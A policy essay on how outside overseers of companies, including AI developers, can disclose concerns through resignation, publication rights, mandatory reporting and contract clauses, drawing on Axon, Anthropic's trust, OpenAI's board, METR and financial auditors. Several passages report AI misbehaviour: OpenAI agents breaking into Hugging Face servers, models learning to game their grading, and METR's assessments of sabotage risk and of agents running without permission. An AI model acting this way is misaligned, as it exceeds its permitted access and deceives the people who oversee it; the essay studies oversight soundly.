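This benefit disappears if overseers are free to explain but rarely do. Suppose only 1% of overseers at companies with a serious problem resigned and disclosed it, while another 29% left quietly. A quiet departure would then raise the estimate to roughly 24% again. The result also depends on how many overseers make false claims. If 2% of overseers at sound companies resigned and wrongly reported a serious problem, an explained resignation would raise the estimate only to about 40%. Outsiders would then have to judge the explanation itself, including whether it gave details that someone could check.

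In theory, a whole body resigning together sends a stronger signal than one member resigning. If all three members of a council leave without explanation, and each decided independently, the estimate rises to about 92%. But members of a small council talk to one another, and one may leave out of solidarity or because they wouldn't enjoy the work without the others. If two members leave only because the first did, the three departures provide no more evidence than one, and the estimate stays at 24%.

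Some evidence suggests that quiet departures carry information. Eckstein and Granov cite research by Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), who found that companies' share prices and operating results tended to be worse after independent directors left. Some directors presumably saw trouble coming, although losing a good director may also cause trouble. The research covered ordinary companies, whose problems show up in the accounts sooner than a weak filter at an AI company would.

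### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, once had an AI Ethics Board of 12 academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board could only advise, but according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), its work led the company to ban facial recognition on its cameras. Its members were freer than most advisers to speak publicly, and had published several reports.

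In spring 2022, after more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser. Police would have used the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and connect them to live camera surveillance. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to announce it without consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

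Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they disclosed the 8–4 vote, explained how the new plan differed from the trial they had considered, and objected that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. They had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, so they were not quitting merely because they had lost a vote. One of the nine was Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*.

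Axon paused the Taser drone project the same day. Smith said that he had wanted to start a conversation and now had a deeper appreciation of the issues (Balsamo, 2022). He called it unfortunate that the nine ethics board members had resigned before Axon could address their technical questions.

The nine departures were not independent, since all the members were reacting to the same announcement and signed the same statement. That hardly mattered, because nobody had to infer their reasons from the number who left. Axon had also announced the plan itself, so they could criticise it without revealing a hidden test or an unreleased product. The overseer in the pathogen example would have to reveal a secret before anyone could understand her objection.

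It's also hard to know how much the resignations contributed to the pause, because Axon was already facing public criticism and the members had rebuked the plan before they left. The pause was temporary. In April 2023 the company was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. In September a spokesperson told The Markup that Axon was still exploring the idea but had nothing for sale.

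The former members kept speaking publicly. In January 2023 they published a report on Taser drones, which recommended among other things that a human make every decision to use force and that local lawmakers approve the drones first. But they could no longer ask Axon's engineers what they were building.

In September 2022, Axon set up the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council to replace the old board. The company described the council as independent, but an Axon executive vice president led it. A year later, The Markup could find no public reports by the council and no copy of its operating principles, and Axon declined to make its members available for interviews. The old board's reports had also disappeared from Axon's website. After nine people publicly gave their views on one product, the public lost its regular source of information about Axon's other products.

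### Departures from the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the first five trustees of the LTBT as Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. Only Shah remains. The company or the trust has given a routine explanation for each departure, including that of Cuéllar, who joined later.

| Trustee | Left | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
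| Jason Matheny | December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts of interest with policy work at the RAND Corporation, the research organisation he ran |
| Paul Christiano | April 2024 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson | January 2026 | They had concluded their terms |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | August 2026 | To become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer |

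*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the explanations given for Matheny's and Christiano's departures. Anthropic (2026) announced Bahl's and Robinson's departures together with Cuéllar's appointment. In the announcement, Bahl wrote that she had been impressed by how seriously the company's leaders approached safety, and Robinson wrote that their commitment to safety and public benefit had endured as Anthropic grew. Cuéllar had joined the trust only in January, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Appoints Former California Supreme Court Justice as First Global Affairs Chief*.

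None of these explanations mentions a disagreement, and outsiders can check several of them. Christiano did go to the government institute, for example, and a trustee who takes a job at Anthropic can't remain financially disinterested. Trustees also serve one-year terms and have demanding careers elsewhere, so some turnover is to be expected.

Frequent turnover makes each departure less informative. Five trustees have left a five-seat body in roughly three years, or about a third of the seats each year. Suppose that 30% of overseers leave each year for ordinary reasons, and that a serious hidden problem adds 25 percentage points, as in the earlier illustration. An unexplained departure would then raise the estimated probability of such a problem from 5% to only about 9%. A good explanation that people can check would make this increase even smaller. These departures are therefore poor evidence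 of trouble at Anthropic. Outsiders would also have little chance of recognising when a trustee had left quietly over a serious problem.

The public might not hear about a resignation promptly. At the end of May 2024, a writer who followed the trust closely still assumed that Matheny was a trustee, about five months after he had left. Anthropic later began listing the trustees on its main company page, so anyone who checks it regularly can now spot a change.

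A former trustee can still give the public a useful warning about AI in general without disclosing anything from a confidential meeting. According to Forbes Australia, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He was worried that companies train models to earn high scores rather than to help people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. He had worked on the problem long before he became a trustee, had left the LTBT more than two years earlier for a job in the same field, and was warning about the industry as a whole, so the speech should not be read as a delayed explanation of his departure.

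### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Directors can also remove the chief executive, a more drastic step than resigning. On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three were outside directors: Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. The fourth was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist.

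OpenAI's announcement said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's ability to do its job. It gave no examples, so employees, investors and reporters had to guess whether he had hidden a dangerous model, a financial problem or something more personal. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

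A few days later, Toner wrote on social media that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a wish to slow down OpenAI's work. She ruled out one popular theory but still told readers little about what Altman had done.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself. According to the summary, the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers concluded that the directors had been entitled to remove Altman but that his conduct had not required it. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable.

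They gave a fuller account in May 2024, six months after the dismissal. In an essay in *The Economist*, they wrote that senior leaders at OpenAI had privately shared grave concerns about Altman with the board, including an allegation that he cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". Toner then gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, rejected the criticism and pointed to WilmerHale's findings.

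More came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo to the three outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the memo's evidence had come from Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer.

The public therefore waited six months for specific allegations and nearly two years to learn where many of them had come from. It's unclear how much of this delay was due to confidentiality duties. The directors also had to consider the risk of lawsuits and the executives who had confided in them, and they may have misjudged how the announcement would sound. But the delay hurt the directors, because employees were deciding within days whether to support Altman and the explanation came too late to inform that choice.

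The summary of the review makes it harder to claim that the directors were raising an alarm about a dangerous product. Toner's examples mostly concern whether the board could trust what Altman told it. A lack of trust is still a safety problem, because an overseer can't judge a test result that the chief executive has misdescribed, but it is harder to explain briefly than a failed test.

### When a listed company must disclose a disagreement

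Form 8-K gives directors of listed American companies one way to explain a resignation despite their confidentiality duty. A company must file the form publicly with the SEC to tell investors about certain important events. The deadline is generally four business days after the event, according to Weil's *Form 8-K Triggering Events* (2025).

Under Item 5.02 of the form, a company must always disclose a director's departure, but it normally doesn't have to give a reason. It must give one if the director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows about the disagreement. The company must then briefly describe the circumstances and attach any letter the director has written to it about them.

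She also has a right of reply. The company must show her its account by the day it files, and if she writes back that the account is wrong, it must publish her response too. In one such response, a former director complained that the company had decided on a dismissal before anyone asked for a resignation, and that the request was made only for appearances.

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), so its directors can now use this rule. Suppose that one of them resigns over the pathogen test and writes to the chief executive that the company released a model with inadequate protection against biological misuse. She has broken no confidence, because he is entitled to know everything in the letter. The company then has to publish it. She would be wise to leave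 out dangerous details, and to state plainly that she is leaving because of the disagreement, since the company might otherwise treat her departure as routine.

The rule rarely works this well in practice. Eckstein and Granov reviewed more than 54,000 Form 8-K filings by S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024 and found 3,825 director resignations, only four of which the companies attributed to a disagreement. Such disclosures also often came after the dispute was already public, which made them less useful to investors.

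Most of the other 3,821 directors no doubt left for ordinary reasons, so the figure doesn't measure how many disputes companies hid. But some disputes seem to have gone unreported. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company cited no disagreement, but news reports later described his objections to its plans for the metaverse. Eckstein and Granov suggest that directors may leave quietly because they fear a lawsuit, want seats on other boards, or don't want to embarrass colleagues who are friends. The paper recommends broader disclosure requirements and stricter enforcement by the SEC.

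A director of an AI company might behave differently, especially if she joined the board because she was worried about catastrophic risks. But if overseers act at all like other directors, the 25% chance of an explained resignation in the earlier illustration is far too high.

Item 5.02 covers a listed company's directors and certain senior officers, so it doesn't appear to apply to the LTBT's trustees. KSL reported that the trustees' power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, yet a trustee could resign over the pathogen test, or refuse another one-year term, without triggering the disclosure that a director's resignation would. Anthropic could report such a departure voluntarily under Item 8.01, which Weil describes as covering other information that may be important to investors. It could also promise in advance to disclose trustees' disagreements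 as it must disclose directors'.

The trustees can use the rule indirectly. If they replace a director over the company's handling of the test, Anthropic must disclose the director's departure, though not necessarily the trustees' reasons. Advisers have no equivalent option, and the rule doesn't help anyone at a company with no publicly registered shares, such as OpenAI in 2023.

The SEC gives companies little room to delay reporting that a director has resigned in protest. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) notes that a company can sometimes postpone reporting the appointment of a new officer. There is no similar exception for a protest resignation.

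### What leaving costs

An overseer who resigns loses access to later test results. She may know that the company's current filter is weak, but she won't learn whether the company fixes it or whether the next model is worse. The company can soon say that her criticism is out of date.

An overseer who resigns also loses her vote. Suppose she and one colleague on a three-member committee, which decides by majority, want to delay a release. They would win 2–1, but if she resigns, the vote is tied 1–1 and her successor decides the matter. An LTBT trustee who resigns also gives up her say in who replaces her.

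Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave. An oversight body that loses its most worried members may look more united simply because fewer of those who remain disagree. Axon's replacement council is consistent with this, although its members may have argued fiercely in private.

Resigning at the wrong moment can be unlawful for a director. In the *Puda Coal* case of 2013, independent directors suspected that the chief executive had stolen company assets. They tried to pursue a lawsuit, met resistance and resigned. Stockholders sued them, and a Delaware judge, Leo Strine, refused to dismiss the case. Gallagher's *Yes, Board Members Can Resign, Except When They Can't* recounts his reasoning that the directors had left the company under the sole control of a man they believed had betrayed it,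 which might breach their duty. He didn't decide whether they were liable. A director who discovered something terrible at an AI company would also have to consider whether leaving would make matters worse.

The overseer can sometimes achieve more by threatening to resign than by resigning. If she tells the chief executive privately that she will leave unless the company strengthens the filter, and he agrees, she keeps her access and her vote. How seriously he takes the threat depends on what would happen if she left. In the earlier illustration, outsiders would put the chance of a serious problem at 24% if she left without explanation and at 87% if she explained why. An overseer who is free to explain her resignation therefore has more influence while in the post, even if she never uses that freedom.

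## Overseers with a right to publish or a duty to report

Some outside overseers can tell the public what they have found without losing their posts. A few technology companies have agreed to give them a publication right, which lets them publish findings without the company's approval. In auditing and banking, the law instead imposes a duty to report, which requires overseers to tell an authority about certain problems whatever their contracts say.

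### DeepMind Health's review panel

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health division in 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital doctors to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. The division needed patients' records, and the public had good reason to wonder what a Google company would do with them, so DeepMind appointed a panel of outsiders to review its work.

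The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that its nine members had broad access to the division and did not have to sign NDAs. The panel knew of only one similar arrangement, at a company called Yoti. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told the Science Media Centre that the panel also had its own budget. It met four times a year and had agreed from the start to publish an annual report, according to the Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*. DeepMind wanted reviewers "who could be angry and critical", Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*.

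The panel's first report came out in July 2017, two days after Britain's privacy regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. The panel agreed that the original agreement with the hospital lacked clarity but found no evidence that anyone had breached a contract or data-sharing agreement, according to ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. This doesn't contradict the regulator's ruling, since a hospital can keep to its contract and still break the law, but someone who read only the panel's report would have got a milder impression than the ruling gave. Quartz also noted that the reviewers didn't seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data, despite their special access to its systems and staff.

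The second report, in June 2018, was tougher on the company's plans. The panel wanted DeepMind to explain how it would make money and what data it might ever transfer to other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent. In one of the panel's examples, reported by Computer Weekly, DeepMind had promised never to connect patients' data to Google accounts or services, which could be read as ruling out Google's cloud, yet one of its cancer research projects was going to use a Google cloud service. The panel also raised the danger of a monopoly, as Lovett reported in *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*. DeepMind published replies to both reports. The first reply (DeepMind Health, 2017) went through the panel's recommendations and listed the changes the company was making.

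Five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health. The panel had been a check on a British business working with British hospitals, and it ended with the move, so it never reviewed the closer relationship with Google that it had just warned about. Because DeepMind had created the panel, it could end the reviews without censoring them.

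### Axon's reports

The ethics board at Axon, the police equipment company, published its first report in June 2019. The board concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify putting it on police body cameras, partly because the technology made more mistakes with some races and genders than others. The board also wanted any police force that adopted the technology to get the public's consent through an open, democratic process. Axon agreed not to put face matching on its cameras at that time. The board's second report, published that October, covered automated licence plate readers, which Axon planned to sell.

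These reports were useful beyond Axon because anyone on a city council could read the reasoning and put the same questions to another supplier. The reports also made Axon's position on face recognition public, so the company would have had to explain any reversal.

The board couldn't publish a considered report on a plan it hadn't heard about, such as Axon's 2022 plan for Taser drones in schools. Its reports also disappeared from Axon's website after most members resigned. A right to publish is more useful if the overseers can publish somewhere the company doesn't control.

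### The Oversight Board and cross-check

In 2021 the Oversight Board reviewed whether Facebook (now Meta) had been right to suspend Donald Trump. Facebook mentioned its cross-check system, which gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before removal, only when the Board asked whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process. In its May ruling, the Board told Facebook to explain cross-check to the public. Facebook answered in June that the system affected only a small number of decisions.

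In September *The Wall Street Journal* reported, based on internal documents, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and had shielded some of them from the normal rules. The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had copied them before she left.

The Board complained in its next transparency report, in October 2021, that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" and that its answer, which referred to "a small number of decisions", was misleading. Facebook conceded that it should not have used that phrase, asked the Board to review cross-check and agreed to give it the documents. The Board concluded in its December 2022 opinion that the system served Meta's business interests more directly than its stated commitment to human rights. Meta accepted 26 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full or in part.

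The facts came out because an employee took documents without permission. The Board could hardly have reported them itself, since Facebook had kept them from it. But its freedom to publish let it publicly accuse the company of misleading it, and it used the embarrassment to get better information. It could do this only as a body, because its confidentiality rules stop members from speaking for themselves. An adviser under a broad NDA who found that the company had misled her might have no lawful way to tell anyone outside it.

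### What METR may publish

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, works as an invited evaluator and has no seat on any company's board or council, so its staff are not quite outside overseers in the sense that a trustee is. But METR sees confidential material and writes for the public, and it usually states the terms it worked under. Those terms have become less restrictive over three years.

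In 2023, METR's staff did their first tests, on GPT-4 and Claude, under NDAs that gave them no right to disclose findings outside the companies. By 2025, METR was publishing full reports after the companies had reviewed them. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed what METR had redacted from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist that OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said the redactions had not affected the conclusions or the tone.

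Later that year, OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between a published OpenAI paper and an earlier draft, because it considered its drafts confidential. METR had included the comparison to show how OpenAI had followed up on its recommendation to state clear criteria for its risk thresholds, the points at which the company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. METR complied, as METR (2025) disclosed in a footnote. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost evidence of how the company had responded to advice, which is one of the hardest things for an outsider to find out.

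METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) tried something new. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. It gave METR both the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR judged them on four questions:

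- what kinds of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether Anthropic's stated reasons for removing it were sound
- whether the redactions balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in knowing
- whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions small and reasonable, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the text. It considered only one group of redactions material to its assessment, those about how much Opus 4 differed from the models before and after it. On METR's advice, Anthropic added a general description of what it had withheld there. Readers of the public report therefore know roughly what is missing and have METR's word that the redactions don't hide a different conclusion.

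The review was less independent in other ways. METR and Anthropic had signed a mutual NDA, so Anthropic checked the document before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and both sides informally understood that it was checking for confidential information, not approving METR's opinions. METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions. Some of those answers evidently needed checking. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which would have made the reasoning a more reliable guide to what the model was doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

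In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed that they could not veto METR's public report on whether AI agents inside the four companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company received a courtesy copy a week before METR planned to publish the report. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could do this on a small scale, but that they could not have made such an operation hard to shut down.

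METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses what the companies got in exchange. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without the public knowing. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it can't do much of this work without access that only the companies can grant.

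A company can also shape an investigation by setting its scope. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. But OpenAI had set the dates in scope, 7 to 13 July, as Greenblatt (2026) noted in a post with the same title. The statement about redactions therefore doesn't cover events outside those dates.

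### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

An outside reviewer also needs employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described allegations that some material had gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

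The three posted a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups about their dismissals. OpenAI responded on 9 October that it had parted with them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what each person had done, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

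The researchers gave a different account in their letter and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave him no further details. He regarded talking to METR as his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

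Outsiders can't tell who is right because the messages that would settle it are confidential. The researchers may have shared something they shouldn't have, and a company that lets evaluators into its offices still needs rules about what staff send them. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, a colleague who heard only that someone had lost his job over his contact with METR might tell the next evaluator less. The letter also put OpenAI's outside overseers in an awkward position, because they could ask the company for the investigation's findings but might then be unable to tell the public whether those findings supported the dismissals.

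Anthropic was more explicit about contact with employees during the 2025 sabotage review. It put out an open call for volunteers and let METR privately contact them and other employees to arrange interviews. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, but that person knew the conversation was permitted.

### Auditors of listed American companies

Financial auditors keep clients' information confidential as part of their job, but US law requires them to report some clients to the government. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out the procedure.

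An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must work out whether one has probably occurred and how it would affect the company's accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, she must tell managers and make sure the board's audit committee knows. Most cases end there, because the company deals with the problem.

If it doesn't, the auditor has to decide whether the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, whether the company has failed to take timely and appropriate action, and whether that failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit opinion or her resignation. If all three are true, she must report her conclusions formally to the board. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send her a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, she has one more business day to give the SEC her own report. Resigning doesn't release her from this duty.

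Private parties can't sue the auditor over her conclusions in a report to the SEC, though the company can still replace her. The SEC treats the reports as investigative records, so they aren't normally public. The public may learn something if she resigns, because a listed company must announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the former auditor.

Auditors seldom end up reporting a client to the SEC. The US Government Accountability Office counted only 29 such reports up to May 2003, a period that included the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The number is probably low partly because the threat of a report persuades most boards to act, and partly because auditors avoid reaching conclusions that would oblige them to report a client who pays them.

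A similar rule would help the overseer in the pathogen example only if the company had broken the law. It would then spare her the difficult choice of whether to be disloyal, and the managers couldn't reasonably blame her for doing what the law required.

### Auditors of British banks

Section 342 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets auditors of banks, insurers and other authorised financial firms give a financial regulator information or opinions from their work without breaching confidentiality or any other duty, provided they act in good faith and reasonably believe that what they share is relevant to the regulator's functions. They don't have to wait for the regulator to ask.

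The section also lets the Treasury turn this permission into an obligation, which it did in 2001. An auditor must now tell the regulator if she reasonably believes that the firm may have broken a relevant requirement in a way that could matter to the regulator's decisions. She must also report if she thinks the firm may no longer meet the conditions of its licence or may not survive as a going concern. Unlike her American counterpart, she doesn't have to give the board a chance to fix the problem first.

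Parliament also required, in section 344, that an auditor who leaves a financial firm tell the regulator about anything connected with her departure that she thinks it should know, or confirm that there is no such matter. The regulator should therefore learn of any serious concerns behind her departure, but the public may not.

The duty grew out of an inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham, which recommended obliging auditors to report after regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991 over a huge fraud. Auditors haven't always complied. While auditing the 2016 accounts of London Capital & Finance, an investment firm, PwC suspected that its client might be involved in fraud. It did not tell the Financial Conduct Authority and eventually approved the accounts. London Capital & Finance collapsed in January 2019, owing more than 11,000 investors about £237 million. In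 2024 the Authority fined PwC £15 million for failing to report its suspicion, the first time it had fined an audit firm. A separate inquiry found that the Authority had also supervised London Capital & Finance badly, so a prompt report might not have saved the investors' money.

### Clinical trial monitoring committees

In a large drug trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. A monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results as they come in, so that someone can step in if the drug is killing people. Its members keep these results secret even from most of the company running the trial, because doctors who knew that one group was doing better might treat patients differently or stop enrolling them.

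The committee normally reports to the trial's sponsor, often the drug company, and recommends that it continue, change or stop the trial. US law makes the sponsor mainly responsible for informing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The sponsor must report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused within 15 days, or within seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. If the sponsor decides that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the affected trials within five working days and notify the FDA. Committee members have no general legal duty to contact the FDA themselves. No statute gives them the kind of protection that auditors have, so they rely on whatever indemnity the sponsor has promised.

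An AstraZeneca trial showed how much it helps if a committee also has a link to the government. On 22 March 2021 the company announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The monitoring committee had seen more recent and less favourable data. It wrote to the company that night and copied the letter to the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had helped set up the committee. Within hours the institute announced that the committee was concerned about outdated information. AstraZeneca soon issued a new figure of 76%.

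The new figure was only slightly lower, and some scientists thought the public dispute had damaged confidence in a good vaccine. But the oversight was remarkably fast. The members told an authority they already worked with rather than the press, and that authority decided what the public needed to know.

| Model | What the overseer would do about the pathogen test under a similar rule | What the public would learn |
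|---|---|---|
| US auditors, Section 10A | Tell managers and the board, then the regulator if they failed to act on an illegal and financially material problem | Usually nothing, unless she resigned |
| UK financial auditors, section 342 | Tell the regulator as soon as she reasonably suspected a significant breach | Nothing, unless the regulator acted publicly |
| Clinical trial committees | Advise the company to delay or withdraw the model, and rely on the company to tell the regulator | Whatever the company or a public sponsor announced |

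The auditors' duties depend on an agency that already regulates the company and knows what to do with a report. AI has fewer such agencies. The EU's AI Office comes closest for general-purpose models. An American overseer would have to choose among bodies that each handle part of the problem. The whistleblower laws in California and the EU mostly allow people to report rather than require it, so individuals must decide whether to report and take much of the blame for their decision.

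### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave its Safety and Security Committee some legal backing. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the plan, and OpenAI made several commitments in return. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only its mission, not stockholders' profits.

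The committee's chair may not sit on the business's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive any safety information its directors get. This should make it harder for managers to give the committee a rosier account than they give the board, though it won't help if they mislead both.

The OpenAI Foundation also has to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. The attorney general should therefore learn of any plan to abolish or weaken the committee before it takes effect, a safeguard that DeepMind Health's reviewers did not have. A failed safety test would not require notice, because it is not a change of governance. If the committee let OpenAI release a model over one member's objections, that member would need another legal basis for telling an attorney general.

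### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. It commits each company to four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

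The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review their compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still wait a long time for the first audit.

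The accord also specifies little about what happens to the findings. Under its main provisions, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the board committee receives the auditor's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. These provisions don't name a regulator as a recipient or promise a public summary. Whether anyone else sees the findings therefore depends on the contract that each company negotiates with its auditor over the next few weeks.

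The quoted provisions also lack the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues considered necessary for trustworthy audits, including disclosure of financial ties between auditor and company, a waiting period before people move between the two, and an official body that can disqualify bad auditors. Without these safeguards, a company can look for a lenient auditor. Still, the accord commits six large developers to letting an outsider check their controls. If even one of them published its auditor's terms, the others would find it harder to justify keeping theirs secret.

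### Four clauses a company could offer

An AI company could give its overseers more freedom without waiting for legislation by adding any of the following clauses to their contracts. The table applies each clause to the overseer who read the pathogen test.

| Clause | What she could reveal | Who would hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Carve-out for authorities | The full result, including the prompts that defeat the filter | A regulator or other named public body |
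| Right to state disagreement | That she opposed the release on safety grounds | Everyone, immediately |
| Delayed publication | That the model helped a novice and that the filter was weak | Everyone, after an agreed period |
| Regular signed statement | Nothing directly, but she could withhold her signature | Everyone, at the next due date |

A carve-out for authorities lets an overseer report to people who can investigate without the threat of a lawsuit. It does the company little harm, because officials can keep trade secrets and dangerous details confidential. If the clause covers only violations of law, it doesn't protect her when a dangerous release is legal, so it should also cover serious risks to public safety. It should rule out retaliation as well, since she may fear losing her seat rather than being sued. Even a well-drafted carve-out can't make the authority competent or interested,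 as investors in London Capital & Finance discovered, and the public may never hear about the report.

An overseer with a right to state disagreement could announce that she had opposed a release on safety grounds without revealing the confidential details behind her objection. She wouldn't have to resign, so she would keep her access and her vote. But readers couldn't tell a well-founded objection from an eccentric one, and the company could describe her as the only person who was worried. If several overseers had the same right, readers could at least count the objections. At a listed company such as Anthropic, a statement like this could also move the share price, so the clause should say how and when she may make it.

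Delayed publication deals with most of the danger from attackers. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in software, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the fix is ready. An overseer could have a similar deadline, which would encourage the company to strengthen the filter quickly. But people are exposed to the danger in the meantime. Ninety days may be much of the time that a model is the company's best, and no delay makes publication safe if the company has released the model's weights and can't fix the copies. The contract therefore needs to let someone other than the company shorten or extend the period.

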